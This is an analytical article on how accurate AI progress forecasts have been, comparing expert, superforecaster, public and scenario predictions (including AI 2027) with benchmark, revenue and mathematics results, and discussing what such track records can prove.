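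The public clearly tends to expect slower progress than experts do, and did so in 71% of comparisons in LEAP's first three surveys. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected somewhat slower progress where they differed, so their place at the bottom of Todd's ranking may depend on which questions he chose. Superforecasters have also changed their forecasts more. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their forecasts by 0.39 of a level, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

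Experts' forecasts hardly differed by profession. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant gap, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Forecasts varied far more within each group than between them. The top quarter of superforecasters, for example, expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, so you can infer little about how fast somebody expects AI to improve from the fact that they are a superforecaster.

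### A group that got the benchmarks right

In a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI to the public, 421 people forecast 2025's AI progress around the start of that year. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
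|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixes to real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
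| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too fast on one and too slow on two. Their success suggests that ordinary extrapolation was good enough for forecasting a year ahead. They missed by 20 points on Cybench, where Epoch found that some had relied on how hard the test seemed and ignored the existing trend. Todd's LEAP forecast for FrontierMath, made in August 2025, was 32% by the end of 2026, less than the AI Digest group had expected a year earlier.

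The survey respondents' biggest error was on revenue. Part of it came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, at the high end of the growth rates respondents expected, gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasts were too low again the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the total at $105 billion by August. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Switching Anthropic to OpenAI's method would have to cut its revenue by 23% to bring the total down to $90 billion, and four months of the year still remained.

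By contrast, an older study of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The large underestimates of revenue are therefore not just a long-standing habit among forecasters.

### An open problem thirty years early

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey included a question about when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey and almost three decades before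 the median forecast.

LEAP's experts, asked in 2025, were closer, partly because their question also counted AI that only "substantially" helped a human solver. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter gave it at least 81%, and another quarter 30% or less. Todd gave an AI solution a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

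An event that happens before a forecast's median date doesn't by itself discredit the forecast, since half of events should happen before their median dates. A researcher with a median of 2054 could still have given 2026 a small chance. Todd's 7% forecast, which he considers a bad miss, is easier to judge because events with that probability should happen about one time in 14.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. If so, that should have made these forecasts too early, but they were too late.

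### How fast did *AI 2027* turn out to be?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027, with enough numbers for readers to check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, published the first grading in February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress that takes 13 months in the scenario would take 20 in reality.

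The average hides large differences:

- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, when the scenario had companies reaching that level in June.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' original model, but at 66% of the pace on the chart they had published, which contained an error.

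The 65% also depends on how Lifland and colleagues averaged the predictions. They grouped similar predictions first because they thought this gave a better guide. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%.

If that pace held, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which lasts a year in the scenario, would begin between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The authors don't expect a constant pace, because compute and staff may grow more slowly while AI does more of the research. At 73% of the scenario's pace, an event it places at the end of 2027 would slip to the end of 2028. The August grade therefore fits Kokotajlo's original median of 2028 well, while Lifland's original median of 2031 would require a pace below 50%.

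The authors had a conflict of interest in grading their own forecast, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, and they first concluded that their forecast had been too fast. Some of the grades would also have been different if they had been given later. In February, the authors judged that AI's help with research was behind the scenario. By November, METR's estimate for Anthropic was five months ahead of it.

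### Company leaders and the economy

Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, also marks as missed Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

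That is a worse record than Todd describes, but the site collects the "loudest" predictions, and those with early deadlines are the first to fail. Some of the misses were close. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code in September 2026, nine months after the deadline. That fits Todd's rule of thumb for one company, but it doesn't make the prediction true of code in general. Whether forecasts about agents were right depends on how they were worded. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own claim that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 fairly accurate because of coding agents.

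AI company leaders' boldest forecasts are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI during President Trump's second term. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, but nothing like that has happened so far.

Most forecasters expected no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd was among them, although he gave AGI by 2030 a significant chance. People with short and long timelines made the same prediction, so its success isn't evidence for either view. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, a little below the actual figure of 5.7%.

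### What can a track record prove?

Todd says two mistakes led him to forecast progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but someone who adds two points every six months will predict 10%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

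Other forecasters probably made the first mistake too, so their misses are not independent. Suppose a forecaster makes eight predictions, each equally likely to prove too slow or too fast. If the predictions are independent, the chance that all eight prove too slow is 0.4%. If they all depend on whether one trend continues, the chance is 50%. A long list of underestimates may therefore reflect little more than a single wrong guess.

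It is also hard to infer a date for AGI from these results. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and that a Millennium Prize solution in 2026 was twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The solution should raise their estimate from 30% to 46%. A result that was equally likely in either case should leave it at 30%, however much it surprised everyone else.

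Benchmark scores seem to provide little evidence about whose AGI timeline is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to match humans by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected a longer wait, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch says the problems in RE-Bench are much tidier than real AI research, so even a score above the human experts' doesn't mean that AI can automate that research. Revenue is a more direct measure of usefulness, since customers are paying, but they may be paying for help with coding rather than for anything that could replace an employee.

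The people scoring the forecasts are not neutral either. Todd had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he sits on the LEAP panel. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch's analysis, and it wants governments and companies to slow AI down. Their numbers are mostly easy to check, but their views could affect which forecasts they score. Todd's verdict on the company leaders is the least certain, because he does not list all their predictions and many were too vague to score.

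The longest-range forecasts remain untested. Almost every scored AI forecast discussed here came due within two years. One exception is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, which AI Forecast Ledger lists among the misses. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about a contest between AI systems and human forecasters, where most questions settled so far are short-range and have plenty of data. Extrapolating a trend works well for a year or two if the trend holds, but a forecast for 2050 depends on when it will break.
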